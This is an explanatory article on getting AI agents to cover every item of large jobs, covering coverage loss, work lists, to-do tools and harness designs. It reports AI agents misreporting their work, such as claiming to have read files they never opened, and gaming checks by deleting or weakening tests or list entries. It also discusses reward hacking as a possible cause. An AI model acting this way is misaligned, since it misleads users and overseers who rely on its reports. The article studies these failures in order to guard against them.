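# Task lists, subagents and checkpoints: getting AI agents to cover every item of a large job

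## Jobs that must cover every item, and where items get lost

Many jobs that people give to AI agents consist of one small task repeated over a long collection, such as checking every file of a program for security flaws, reading every contract for a certain clause, or converting every test in a test suite. Each file, contract or test is an item, and the job is complete only when the agent has handled all of them. Coverage is the share of items the agent actually handled, which can differ a good deal from the share it reports.

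A summary of 100 customer reviews can still be decent if the agent read only 80 of them. But an audit fails if the agent skips the one file that stores unencrypted card numbers, however carefully it read the other 99. The gap is also hard for a reader to notice, because a report based on 80 files can have the same headings and confident tone as one based on 100. To find it, someone would have to check the report against a list of the files, and few people do. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that the agent's report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

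### The parts of an agent system

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Anthropic's documentation page *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the request, calls a tool (to open a file, for example), receives the result and repeats. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, runs the loop and determines when it stops. Anthropic calls its coding product, Claude Code, the harness and Claude the model inside it.

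Everything the model considers at one time must fit in its context window, a limited amount of text measured in tokens, or word fragments. The request, the opened files and the model's own earlier messages all take up room there. When a long job fills the window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) warns that each summary loses detail, and that special cases in the instructions can be lost this way.

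A subagent is a separate agent with its own context window that does one part of the job. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, subagents run within a single session and report only to the parent. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the job, starts the subagents and gathers their results. Together they often follow map-reduce, a pattern from large-scale data processing. The "map" step applies the same operation to each part separately, and the "reduce" step combines the partial results.

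### How often agents leave files unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured coverage directly with a test suite called OverclaimBench. They gave twelve models five review jobs, each ending in a one-page brief. The agents had to assess the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100 files), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), vet 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and turn a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan. Eight commercial models ran in their vendors' command-line products, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts did not pressure the agents to conceal anything and asked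 them to report how they had scoped the review.

The researchers used each run's transcript, which records every tool call and result, to determine what the agent had read. A file counted as "touched" once a tool result, from the main agent or a subagent, included at least one line that occurs in no other file. A filename in a directory listing did not count. This rule is very lenient, since an agent that has seen one line of a 300-line file gets credit for the whole file. Every unique line appeared in the tool results in only 19.3% of runs, and among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

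Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A second model then compared the final report from each of these runs with the coverage record. In 409 of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. This is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. In another 213, the agent did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in 65.9%.

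In some runs, the agent's report gave a false impression of how much it had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of the 221 files in the release check and told the user that it had read every one, "not a sample". The one planted defect it missed was in a file it had never opened. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files. That was true, but compiling a file does not show the model its contents, and the model never opened 85 of them. Some reports were honest. In one proof review, Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap in its account.

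Limited context space does not explain the skipped items well. The five collections range from 17,381 to 380,878 tokens, and the smallest context window among the eight commercial models is 500,000 tokens. The proof collection fills 76% of that window, and an agent also needs room for its own reasoning, so space may have been tight for that model on that job. The other four collections would each fill 27% or less. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 left 59 of 100 files unopened, although the text of the whole collection would have filled under 2% of its window. The researchers could not rule out an effect of context limits for the four open-weight models.

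Skipping files made agents miss defects. Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm whose response action was switched off, and recorded every line a reader would need to identify each one. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all of those lines had reached them, and 1.8% otherwise. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for runs that touched every file, but this comparison is only a rough measure of the effect of skipping because it pools jobs of unequal difficulty. Agents that admitted a gap let their users know there was more to check, but they missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where errors are hard to spot.

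Covering every item is necessary for a good review but does not guarantee one. The 83.2% figure means that about one defect in six went unreported, even though the agent had all the evidence in front of it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument.

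The exact rates probably don't carry over very well to other jobs. The researchers designed the collections to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they tuned the jobs mostly against Claude Opus. A sensible engineer might also write a one-page security brief from targeted searches without opening every file. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they set such a low bar for "touched". An agent's failure to say that it left files unopened is hard to defend.

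Studies of everyday use find the same behaviour at lower rates. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also classified 339 claims from cases where the agent backed down after a user challenged it. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one of these cases, the agent said all changes to a web form were in place, but two of the page's controls still worked the old way. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked only for severe cases and found that agents oversold their success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting a test it could not convert. Both studies drew on the same public collection of sessions, so most of the gap between 37% and 2% probably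 comes from what each study counted. Neither figure is specific to jobs that had to cover a long list. The OverclaimBench rates are a closer guide for those jobs, with the reservations above.

### Why agents stop early

Anthropic calls this behaviour "agentic laziness", though nobody has demonstrated the motive that the name suggests. Its example is an agent that addresses 35 of the 50 items in a security review and then declares the job done.

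*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Of the 1,053 runs that did not reach all required outcomes, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared the case finished with required work still open. Only 219 reached the limit on actions. Reviewers found that 717 closing summaries clearly claimed completion, but 233 of these (32%) came from incomplete runs. When the researchers gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. So agents that seem to give up may sometimes not know what work remains. This explanation fits OverclaimBench less well, because the agent there could list the files in its folder at any time.

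Smyth and colleagues propose that the cause lies in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good responses. They suggest that this stage rewards responses that look complete without reliably checking that they are. On a short task, looking complete and being complete coincide, but on a long and tedious one, doing the work takes a lot of effort while claiming to have done it still takes little.

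They describe two ways this could happen. In specification gaming, where a model satisfies the measured signal but misses its purpose, graders reward a convincing summary, and a candid note about unread files may even lower the score. Goal misgeneralization can happen without any grading mistake. If the training tasks were always small enough for the model to do everything it reported, training would have rewarded finishing the work and reporting it as finished equally, and the difference would appear only later, on longer jobs. The researchers add that developers often give a single reward for an entire run, so a high score can reinforce skipped steps along with everything else.

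The study did not test these proposals, but there is some circumstantial support for them. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI said it reduced these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, so either the remedy was too narrow or the problem has other causes as well.

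Someone with a pile of contracts to check can change how the job is arranged, though not how the model was post-trained, and it helps to know where items get lost. One option is to divide the work. In OverclaimBench, this improved coverage but didn't make the agents any more likely to disclose the remaining gaps.

### The four points of loss

A hypothetical company wants to know who pays under each of its 1,200 supplier contracts if a delivery causes damage. An orchestrator lists the contracts, subagents read them and look for the liability clause, and a merge step (the "reduce" of map-reduce) puts the answers into one table. A contract will be missing from the table if it is lost at any of four points in this process.

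A contract may be missing from the list. The document system might show only the first page of results, or the contract might be in a folder that the orchestrator did not search. *PORA* (2026) includes instructions for agents that work in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and one of them warns that a collection of exactly five items may be only the default first page. If it is, an agent that doesn't check for more pages will process those five and miss the rest. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a simulated online shop. In all 50 failed runs of one GPT-5.6 model on the hard version, the model stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product, although the best one was on a later page.

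A contract can also be on the list without any agent reading it. Anthropic's example of 35 items out of 50 illustrates this loss, which is probably the main one in OverclaimBench. An agent may open the first forty contracts, keep seeing the same standard wording, and fill in the remaining rows with what it expects the other contracts to say. Those rows look like any others, so the loss is harder to spot than an empty cell.

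A subagent can also read a contract properly and fail to pass on the answer. It may crash, run out of time or report only the contracts that stood out. Many systems are designed to use condensed reports. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes one where the main agent receives only condensed summaries from its subagents. The main agent never receives whatever a summary leaves out. In OverclaimBench, eight of the 200 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models at first delivered no review, and some ended with a message that work was still under way. The researchers reran those eight and used the second result.

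Finally, an answer can come back and still be left out of the table. An orchestrator that combines dozens of partial results may treat two contracts with the same supplier as duplicates, or shorten a long list while rewriting it. In Anthropic's version of map-reduce, called fan-out-and-synthesize, the final step waits for all the subagents before merging their outputs. This guards against merging too soon, but doesn't by itself ensure that the merged table includes every row.

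The rate at each point is the share of the items reaching it that get past it. Coverage is the product of the four rates.

coverage = (listed ÷ all items) × (worked ÷ listed) × (returned ÷ worked) × (merged ÷ returned)

The intermediate counts cancel, leaving merged items divided by all items. The formula is therefore exact, even if losses at different points have a common cause, as long as each rate is a fraction of the items left after the previous point. If an agent worked on an item but the result never reached the table, the item counts as not covered, because the person who ordered the job can't use it.

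Suppose the rates for the contracts are 0.97, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97. These figures are as invented as the contracts.

| Point | Rate | Contracts left | Lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 0.97 | 1,164 | 36 |
| Worked | 0.95 | 1,106 | 58 |
| Returned | 0.98 | 1,084 | 22 |
| Merged | 0.97 | 1,051 | 33 |

Coverage comes to about 0.876, which leaves some 149 contracts missing. Each step has a success rate of 95% or better, so an engineer who inspected any one of them might not see a problem. Perfecting the worst step, so that the subagents read every contract on the list, would raise coverage only to about 0.92. If all four steps had the same success rate, each would have to get about 99.75% of its items through to reach 99% coverage, and 12 contracts would still be missing.

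The harm from 149 missing contracts depends on which ones they are. Suppose five of the 1,200 contain a ruinous liability clause. If contracts are lost at random, the chance that all five make it into the table is 0.876^5, or about 52%. Real losses are probably less random, because a forgotten folder or a crashed subagent can leave out a whole group of contracts. If the five bad contracts are in the same folder, the company will tend to find all of them or none. In one OverclaimBench run, the 22 unopened files all belonged to a few related parts of the infrastructure, and the only planted defect was among them.

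The finished table has 1,051 rows, each with an answer, so anyone who checks only for empty cells will think it is complete. Comparing the table with the orchestrator's list of 1,164 contracts would reveal 113 of the missing ones, but not the other 36, which never got onto the list.

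## Listing every item before the work starts

A job that must cover everything should start with a work list, to avoid losses like the 36 contracts that never got onto the orchestrator's list. A work list is a fixed list of all the items, kept outside the model's memory, with an identifier and a status for each one.

Without a work list, an agent stops when it judges that it has finished, and nobody can prove that it missed something. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a method for whole-codebase jobs in *Agentic MapReduce* (2026). The paper calls a search agent's assurance that it has looked everywhere "unfalsifiable". Smyth and colleagues had fixed the set of files beforehand, which is the only reason they could prove that agents had left some unread.

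How good the list can be depends on the kind of set. In a closed set, such as a folder, one system stores every item. In a filtered set, only some of the stored items matter, and someone has to find out which. In an open set, such as every event of a certain kind reported on the web, nobody knows the total.

### Closed sets

Ordinary code is a better choice than a model for listing a closed set, because it can list every item, while a model can drop a few names from a list of a thousand without any sign of an error. But the code has to request the whole set. Google's *Method: files.list*, the reference page for listing files in Google Drive, lists a default limit of 100 files per request for shared drives and a maximum of 1,000. When more files may remain, the response includes a token for requesting the next page. If the 1,164 listed contracts were on a shared drive, one default request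 would return fewer than 9% of them.

The code should stop only when a response has no token. A short page doesn't mean the list has ended, since the service may return fewer files than the code requested. Google warns in the documentation for an older version that a page can even be empty before the end of the list.

Agents meet similar limits when they list files with their own tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's tool for finding files by name returns at most 100 files and flags when it has cut the list short. On macOS and Linux the model normally uses shell commands instead, and if the output is too long, it receives a preview and a file path. In both cases the model can tell that the output is incomplete, but it still has to retrieve the rest.

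Models sometimes work from an incomplete list. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 simulated office tasks. Many of the search tools return at most five results, a limit stated in their descriptions. In one failure, a search returned five calendar events, and the model treated them as the full set when there were more. Models misuse search less often than they did in 2024, but even the best still do so occasionally. The strongest, Claude Fable 5, completes 97.7% of the tasks.

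Some tasks in the original benchmark were impossible. They required finding the person with the fewest or most tasks on a board of 300, but the search returned five tasks at a time and no tool listed the people. Styles and Miller raised the limit for that search to 200. It is worth checking whether an agent's tools can return every item before blaming the agent for an incomplete list.

Files in subfolders are also commonly missed. A request for a folder's contents often returns the names of its subfolders but not the files in them, so the code has to repeat the request at every level. Some tools also skip certain files by design. Claude Code's text search leaves out files that the project's version-control system is set to ignore, while its search by file name includes them, so the two can produce different lists for the same folder. Google Drive's listing, by contrast, includes files in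 the trash unless the request excludes them.

Duplicates inflate the number of items on a list, which can hide missing ones. Code can detect identical copies by comparing their contents, but a person has to decide whether a draft and the signed version count as one contract or two before anyone relies on the count.

### Filtered sets

Suppose a company wants to find every security flaw in a program of 50,000 files. Most of the files are irrelevant, and having a model read them all would be expensive. An agent could search for the relevant ones, but then it would again decide for itself when to stop. Searching also takes up much of an agent's effort. *FastContext* (2026), cited by Cognition, analyzed 300 coding-agent runs and found that reading and searching accounted for 56.2% of the tool-use turns.

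Agentic MapReduce, which Cognition described in July 2026, has ordinary code do the searching. It has four stages:

1. **Plan.** An agent studies the repository (the project's collection of files) and writes selectors, which are relevance tests that code can run without a model. A selector can be a simple text pattern or a query about the structure of the code, such as one that finds every caller of a certain function. For a security scan, selectors might pick out the places where outside requests enter the program or where it checks a user's permissions.
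2. **Shard.** Code runs the selectors over every file. Each match produces a signal, a short record of where the match occurred, which selector produced it and on what evidence. Files without a signal drop out, and the code groups the others into batches of limited size. These batches are the finite queue.
3. **Map.** Each batch goes to a new Devin session with its own context. The session investigates every candidate, reads whatever surrounding code it needs and returns zero or more findings.
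4. **Reduce.** Another session takes the results from the batches that produced findings, removes duplicates and combines related findings. For example, it might notice that two minor flaws in different batches add up to a serious one.

Security Swarm, Cognition's scanner built on this method, then tries to reproduce each serious finding on a running copy of the program.

Cognition states that coverage is "guaranteed by construction", because the selectors run over every file and the scan ends only when the queue is empty. That is a fair claim about the files in the queue, provided each session investigates its whole batch. But Cognition acknowledges that a file that matches no selector never reaches a worker, so poor selectors can leave relevant files out of the queue.

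Coverage therefore depends on the selectors' recall, the share of relevant files that at least one selector matches. If 100 files contain a flaw and the selectors match 90 of them, the workers can finish the queue without being assigned the other ten. Similarly, if the company with the supplier contracts filtered them by the word "liability", it would miss a contract in which the supplier agrees to "indemnify" the buyer, along with any contract stored only as a scanned image.

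Cognition accepts this tradeoff because selectors are written down, so a developer can read them, test them on known examples and fix them. If an agent overlooks a file during a free search, there is no written rule to correct.

The available figures don't show how good the selectors are. Cognition's *Evaluating Security Swarm* reports the company's own test of its scanner and three rivals on 50 published vulnerabilities in real projects. Each scanner received the last version of the code before the fix. All 50 became public after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A scanner scored a hit if an AI judge decided that one of the scanner's findings described the published flaw.

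| Scanner | Vulnerabilities found (of 50) | Recall | Average cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Security Swarm | 36 | 72% | $90.23 |
| Claude Security | 34 | 68% | $131.87 |
| Codex Security | 24 | 48% | not given |
| Cursor Security | 13 | 26% | $4.60 |

The 72% is the recall of the whole scanner, and Cognition gives no separate figure for the selectors. Any stage could have caused the 14 misses. For example, runs on the library facil.io found the right file and reported real defects in it, but not the one on the answer key, so the selectors probably didn't cause that miss.

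A sample of 50 also leaves a wide margin of error, roughly 58% to 83% for the top score, and the lead over Claude Security is only two vulnerabilities. Cognition did not count false alarms. It favoured small and medium-sized projects, and the largest one it describes has 1,754 files, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works on the 50,000-file repositories Cognition recommends it for.

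Later scans process only files that have changed since the previous scan. This saves money, but a file that the selectors wrongly rejected will probably go unexamined until someone edits it.

A team can check its filter by running it on files already known to be relevant and by reading a random sample of the files it rejects. If none of 300 sampled files is relevant, then probably less than 1% of all the rejected files are. With 50,000 rejected files, that could still leave up to 500 relevant ones. When the whole set is small enough to read, skipping the filter is safer.

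### Open sets

With an open set, the list grows during the search and can look finished at any length. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of search as filling in a table. Each row is an item, and each column is a fact the user wants about it. Some agents look for candidate rows and good sources, while others fill in cells and attach the passage that supports each value. A shared map records whether each cell is missing, filled, uncertain or unreachable, and an orchestrator sends agents to the gaps.

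Once every table has at least one row, SearchOS calculates coverage like this:

coverage = filled cells ÷ all cells in the known rows

This is cell coverage, which can reach 100% while most of the set is missing, because a row that no agent has found isn't counted in the denominator. Row coverage is the share of all existing rows that the table contains, and calculating it requires a total from another source. Zhang and colleagues state that their formula measures coverage of known rows, not exhaustive enumeration.

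In one of their runs, the agents had to list Michael Phelps's medals in individual events at the Olympic Games and the World Aquatics Championships. After two agents had reported back, every cell in the table had a value, but the table had only 16 rows, and the agents' reports implied about 31 eligible events. The orchestrator audited the scope, found that years and competitions were missing, and sent agents to fill the gaps. The table grew to 33 rows and then to 35. If 35 is the correct total, the table had only 46% of the rows it needed when it first looked complete.

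The audit had a larger number to check against only because the reports happened to imply one, and even that number was apparently too low. The longer table was not very accurate either, with a row-level F1 of 28.2 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of the answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the agent found. At row level, a single wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong.

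Another run, which started from a better list, collected details of the ten most popular songs on Spotify in 2024, both worldwide and in the United States. An agent first located the two official rankings, and the orchestrator entered all 20 rows before any agent looked up songwriters or release dates. The final table had a row-level F1 of 85.0. Zhang and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the comparison proves little by itself. Looking for a published list first is still sensible, because it can turn an open-ended set of items into a fixed one.

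The benchmark *WideSearch* (Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that require a complete table of facts from the web. The best system got only 7% of the tables entirely right, while people who had enough time and checked one another's work came close to 100%. The benchmark's "item-level" F1 counts each cell of a table as an item.

Cell scores have since risen. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many AI models, reported a top item-level F1 of 84.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SearchOS scored 80.3 and a basic single agent scored 72.9, both counting only the best of three runs. On the original leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 57.9 but scored 70.3 when only the best of four runs counted, so someone who runs SearchOS once should expect less than 80.3. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 65.8% for search agents using GPT-5.6-Luna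 on 100 of the questions. An agent that could also operate a browser scored 66.0% at nearly four times the model cost.

These scores mix missing rows with wrong cells. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) separated the two for 20 agents on 228 tables about Korean subjects. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 for finding the right rows but 53.7 for getting whole rows right, and 19.3% of its tables were perfect. Larger sets were not noticeably harder. More searching didn't help much either. The two systems that made the most tool calls per table, 66 and 57, were among the lowest scorers, while GPT-5.5 made 33.

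Jeong's benchmark leaves out the sets that are hardest to list, so its results don't show that agents in general can find nearly every row and only struggle to fill in the cells. It uses sets with clear boundaries, such as the teams in a league season, and it includes a table only if a second agent, working from the question alone, produced closely matching rows.

For harder sets, there may be no complete answer to score against. *Table-as-Search* (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes an exhaustive reference answer as computationally infeasible for tasks that combine many items with complex conditions, and instead uses a reference table that is updated over time. An agent's report on such a set should give the number of items found, the sources searched and the date, without claiming to be complete. Comparing two separate searches can also help estimate how many items both missed.

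### Drawing up the list of contracts

The hypothetical company has 1,164 files in its contracts folder and 1,200 suppliers in its finance system. These totals count different things. One supplier could have two contracts, and one contract with amendments could take up three files. The company therefore first has to decide what counts as an item, and it chooses one contract together with its amendments.

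Each contract then needs an identifier that stays the same when someone renames a file or sorts the table. If every supplier has exactly one contract, the supplier number is enough. If not, the company needs to add a contract number, because an identifier that is too broad can merge separate items. In the Spotify run, "Espresso" was first in both rankings. The table kept both entries because it identified each row by ranking and position, but it would have lost one if it had used the song title.

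The finance system's total is useful because it doesn't depend on the folder. Recounting the folder would give 1,164 however many contracts were stored elsewhere. The company should compare the two sources supplier by supplier, because the difference between the totals can understate how many contracts are missing. If each of the 1,164 files is a contract with a different supplier, 36 suppliers have no file. A search finds 19 of their contracts in the folder of a firm the company bought, 11 in the legal department's archive and six in old emails, which brings the list to 1,200. If 20 of the original files had been duplicates, the totals would still have differed by 36, but 56 contracts would have been missing.

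The finance system can have gaps too. A supplier that signed a contract but never sent an invoice might appear in neither source, so it would be worth checking a third, such as the purchasing department's register.

Some contracts may turn out not to need review, for example because they expired long ago. The company should keep them on the list and record why it excluded them and who decided. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether a missing contract was excluded or lost. An agent can suggest exclusions, but a person or a fixed rule should approve them, because an agent that can remove difficult items from the list can reach 100% coverage without doing the work. If a file is password-protected, the agent should ask for the password, and the file should stay on the list in the meantime.

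Once the list is ready, the company saves a dated copy that the agents can't change. The folder will keep changing, possibly while the code is still listing it. Google warns that results may differ from what the code expects if someone adds or removes files between one page and the next.

The company also needs a rule for late additions. It could add any contract signed before the freeze date and note the new total, which would be 1,201 after one addition, and leave newer contracts for the next review. If a subagent finds an unlisted contract, it reports the contract to the orchestrator, which applies the rule and records the change. Before the job closes, the code lists the folder's contents again and compares them with the frozen copy, in case a contract signed before the freeze was filed late.

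## Tracking each item with a to-do list

The company's frozen list names 1,200 contracts but doesn't yet show which ones an agent has read. Someone could work that out from the transcript afterwards, but by then the agent has stopped. If the system records each contract's status during the job, the agent, the harness and the user can all check which contracts are still open.

Coding agents often write their own to-do lists and update them as they work. Because the agent decides what goes on it, a to-do list is a weaker safeguard than a work list.

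### How to-do tools work

In Claude Code, the model edits its to-do list through tool calls. An older tool, TodoWrite, took the whole list as input, so the model had to write out every entry again to tick one off. Anthropic has since split it into tools that handle single entries. TaskCreate adds an entry, TaskUpdate changes the entry with a given ID, and TaskList and TaskGet let the model read the list back.

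The difference matters most for long lists. If a list has 1,200 entries of 15 tokens each, ticking one entry under the old design means rewriting all 18,000 tokens, and ticking every entry one at a time takes more than 21 million. Each rewrite could also leave an entry out. A list with a few broad entries would use far fewer tokens.

Claude Code shows the user up to five tasks at a time, each marked as pending, in progress or complete. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode* documentation page, tasks persist through compaction, and several sessions can share a list by using a named folder under `~/.claude/tasks/`. But the agent still controls the list and can empty it, since a user can have it do so by typing "clear all tasks". In the version that Anthropic documented in September 2025, entries also disappeared once the agent had completed every task in their group, which left no list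 to compare with the results.

Claude Code now provides these tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list, and that developers need to turn the tools on only if their own software reads the tool calls, for example to display progress. That may be fine for a job with eight steps, but the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each left dozens of files unopened in single OverclaimBench runs, so their internal tracking isn't enough for jobs of that length.

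### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a harness built around a much stricter list. The example task, building a copy of the claude.ai website, took many sessions, and each one started with no memory of the one before.

Anthropic designed the harness to prevent two failures. Agents tended to attempt the whole website at once, run out of context partway through and leave a half-built feature and no notes for the next session. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot already worked and declare the job done.

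In the harness, the first session only does setup. It writes a start-up script, a progress log and a file of more than 200 features. Each feature has a description, test steps and a "passes" field set to false. For the "New Chat" button, the steps include clicking it and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. Each later session reads the notes, works on one feature, tests it and changes its "passes" field to true.

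According to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Feature Tracking*, the agent may change only each entry's "passes" field and may not delete entries. It must test a feature from end to end before marking it as passing. The file is in JSON, a structured data format, because models are less likely to casually edit JSON than ordinary text.

In ZengLeiPro's copy of the *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a small version of the harness, a session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours. The demo restricts which commands the agent can run, but the agent can write to the project folder, which contains the feature list.

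The number 200 comes from the prompt, and the demo's instructions suggest lowering it to between 20 and 50 for a quicker run. A fully ticked list therefore means that the website does everything the model thought of in the first session. A list of the contracts is easier to check for completeness, because the contracts exist independently of the list.

In 2026, Anthropic described a revised harness that let one session run through the whole build, with compaction where necessary. The earlier harness had cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written notes, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", wrapping up early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Anthropic dropped these resets because Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem.

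In the new harness, the agent that does the work also no longer makes the final judgment on it. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the features, and an evaluator uses the running program and grades it. Before each stage, or "sprint", the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what counts as done. The sprint fails if any grade falls below its threshold. One sprint on a game-making program had 27 criteria.

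Anthropic made this change because agents tended to praise their own work. The separate evaluator was also lenient by default. In early runs it found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work, and correcting this took several rounds of prompt changes. In a comparison on the game maker, the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the harness produced a playable game. This is a single comparison, and the harness differed from the single agent in several ways, so it is weak evidence for the effect of the written criteria alone.

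With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the work once at the end. It kept the planner, because without one the generator built a smaller program. Anthropic reasons that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. This is a good reason to remove an expensive part, but there is less to gain from removing a list that ordinary code maintains, because it costs very little to run.

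### How a list loses items

An agent with 40 contracts might write one entry for contracts 1 to 10 and another that reads "review the remaining contracts". Once the agent ticks the second entry, the user can't tell whether it reviewed all 30 remaining contracts or only five. This problem is easy to spot because the list has fewer entries than there are items, or uses words such as "remaining" and "other". Having code create one entry per item, using the identifiers on the work list, fixes it. In a job with 1,200 items, the model doesn't need every entry in its context, because the harness can show it the current work and a count of what is still open.

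Even with one entry per contract, an agent can tick an entry without doing the work. Typical signs are several entries marked done in a row with no file opened in between, or a finished entry with an empty result. A tick should require evidence that code can check. For the supplier contracts, this could be the exact wording of the liability clause and its page number. The code searches that contract for the wording and rejects the tick if it isn't there.

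The harness's log can also show whether the contract's text reached the model. A tool call on the file is weaker evidence, because an agent can compile a file without reading it, as one did in OverclaimBench. "No such clause" is the hardest answer to check because there is nothing to quote, so a person should reread a sample of the contracts that got this answer.

Agents sometimes change the list itself. *Feature List as Immutable Contract*, by Balic, warns that an agent may "pass" its tests by deleting or weakening them. A developer describes such a case in *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026). An agent can do the same to a work list by removing entries, which lowers the total, or by making them vaguer, such as changing "find who pays for delivery damage" to "look at the contract".

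Instructions can reduce this. The developer added one line to the agent's standing instructions, saying that the only thing worse than a failing test was a reduction in test coverage, and the problem never came back. MacIver (2026) uses a script that forces down the number of lines of code that no test runs, and explicitly tells the agent not to raise the limit or edit the script without a person's permission. He says this works "most of the time".

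A work list can be protected more strictly than test files. Agents often have good reasons to edit test files, so blocking every edit would get in the way, but they have no good reason to delete a contract from the list. The agent can send an identifier, a status and some evidence to a small program that updates the list and has no command for deleting entries.

If the list exists only in the conversation, compaction could also turn "0388, 0391 and 0402 still unread" into "most contracts reviewed", and a new session would start without the list. A user might notice that rough descriptions have replaced exact identifiers, or that the agent is repeating work. Keeping the list in a file and having the harness reread it before each new piece of work solves both problems.

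### Five statuses

Claude Code's three statuses and the feature file's true-or-false mark have no place for a contract that the agent can't open, or one that a person has decided to leave out. The agent would have to leave the entry open forever, tick it falsely or remove it. Five statuses cover these cases:

| Status | Meaning | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | No agent is working on the item, and it still needs handling | The identifier |
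| In progress | An agent is working on the item now | Which agent, and when it started |
| Done | The result is saved and has passed the evidence check | The result and its evidence |
| Failed | An agent tried but produced no acceptable result | The reason and the number of attempts |
| Excluded | The item doesn't need handling | The reason, and the person or rule that approved it |

The five counts must always add up to the number of items on the frozen list. If they don't, an entry has disappeared or appeared twice.

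Suppose the legal department excludes 30 expired contracts, the agents finish 1,150, and 20 fail because they need a password. The run can end because no items are still open, but the job isn't complete. The agents have covered 1,150 of the 1,170 contracts that needed review, or 98.3%. The report should name the 20 that failed, and they go back to pending when the passwords arrive.

If an agent crashes while working on an item, the harness should never mark that item as done. It should return the item to pending, or mark it as failed after repeated attempts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of a multi-agent system called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

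### Does showing the agent its list help?

In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three separate conditions, which work like a very short to-do list. They found what they call illusory completion, in which an agent treats a question as solved even though some conditions are unverified or contradicted by the evidence. Even the most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave an answer that its search results did not fully support in 52.1% of cases.

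Ko and colleagues then added a tracker called LiveLedger. After each search, a separate model call records which conditions the evidence supports for each candidate answer, and the agent sees this record before its next step. They tested it on Tongyi DeepResearch and on ReAct, a standard loop of reasoning and tool use, with two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss.

| Agent | Correct, without tracker | Correct, with tracker | Not fully supported, without tracker | Not fully supported, with tracker |
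|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 50.7% | 76.3% | 49.8% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 41.4% | 62.8% | 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 58.9% | 52.1% | 51.4% |

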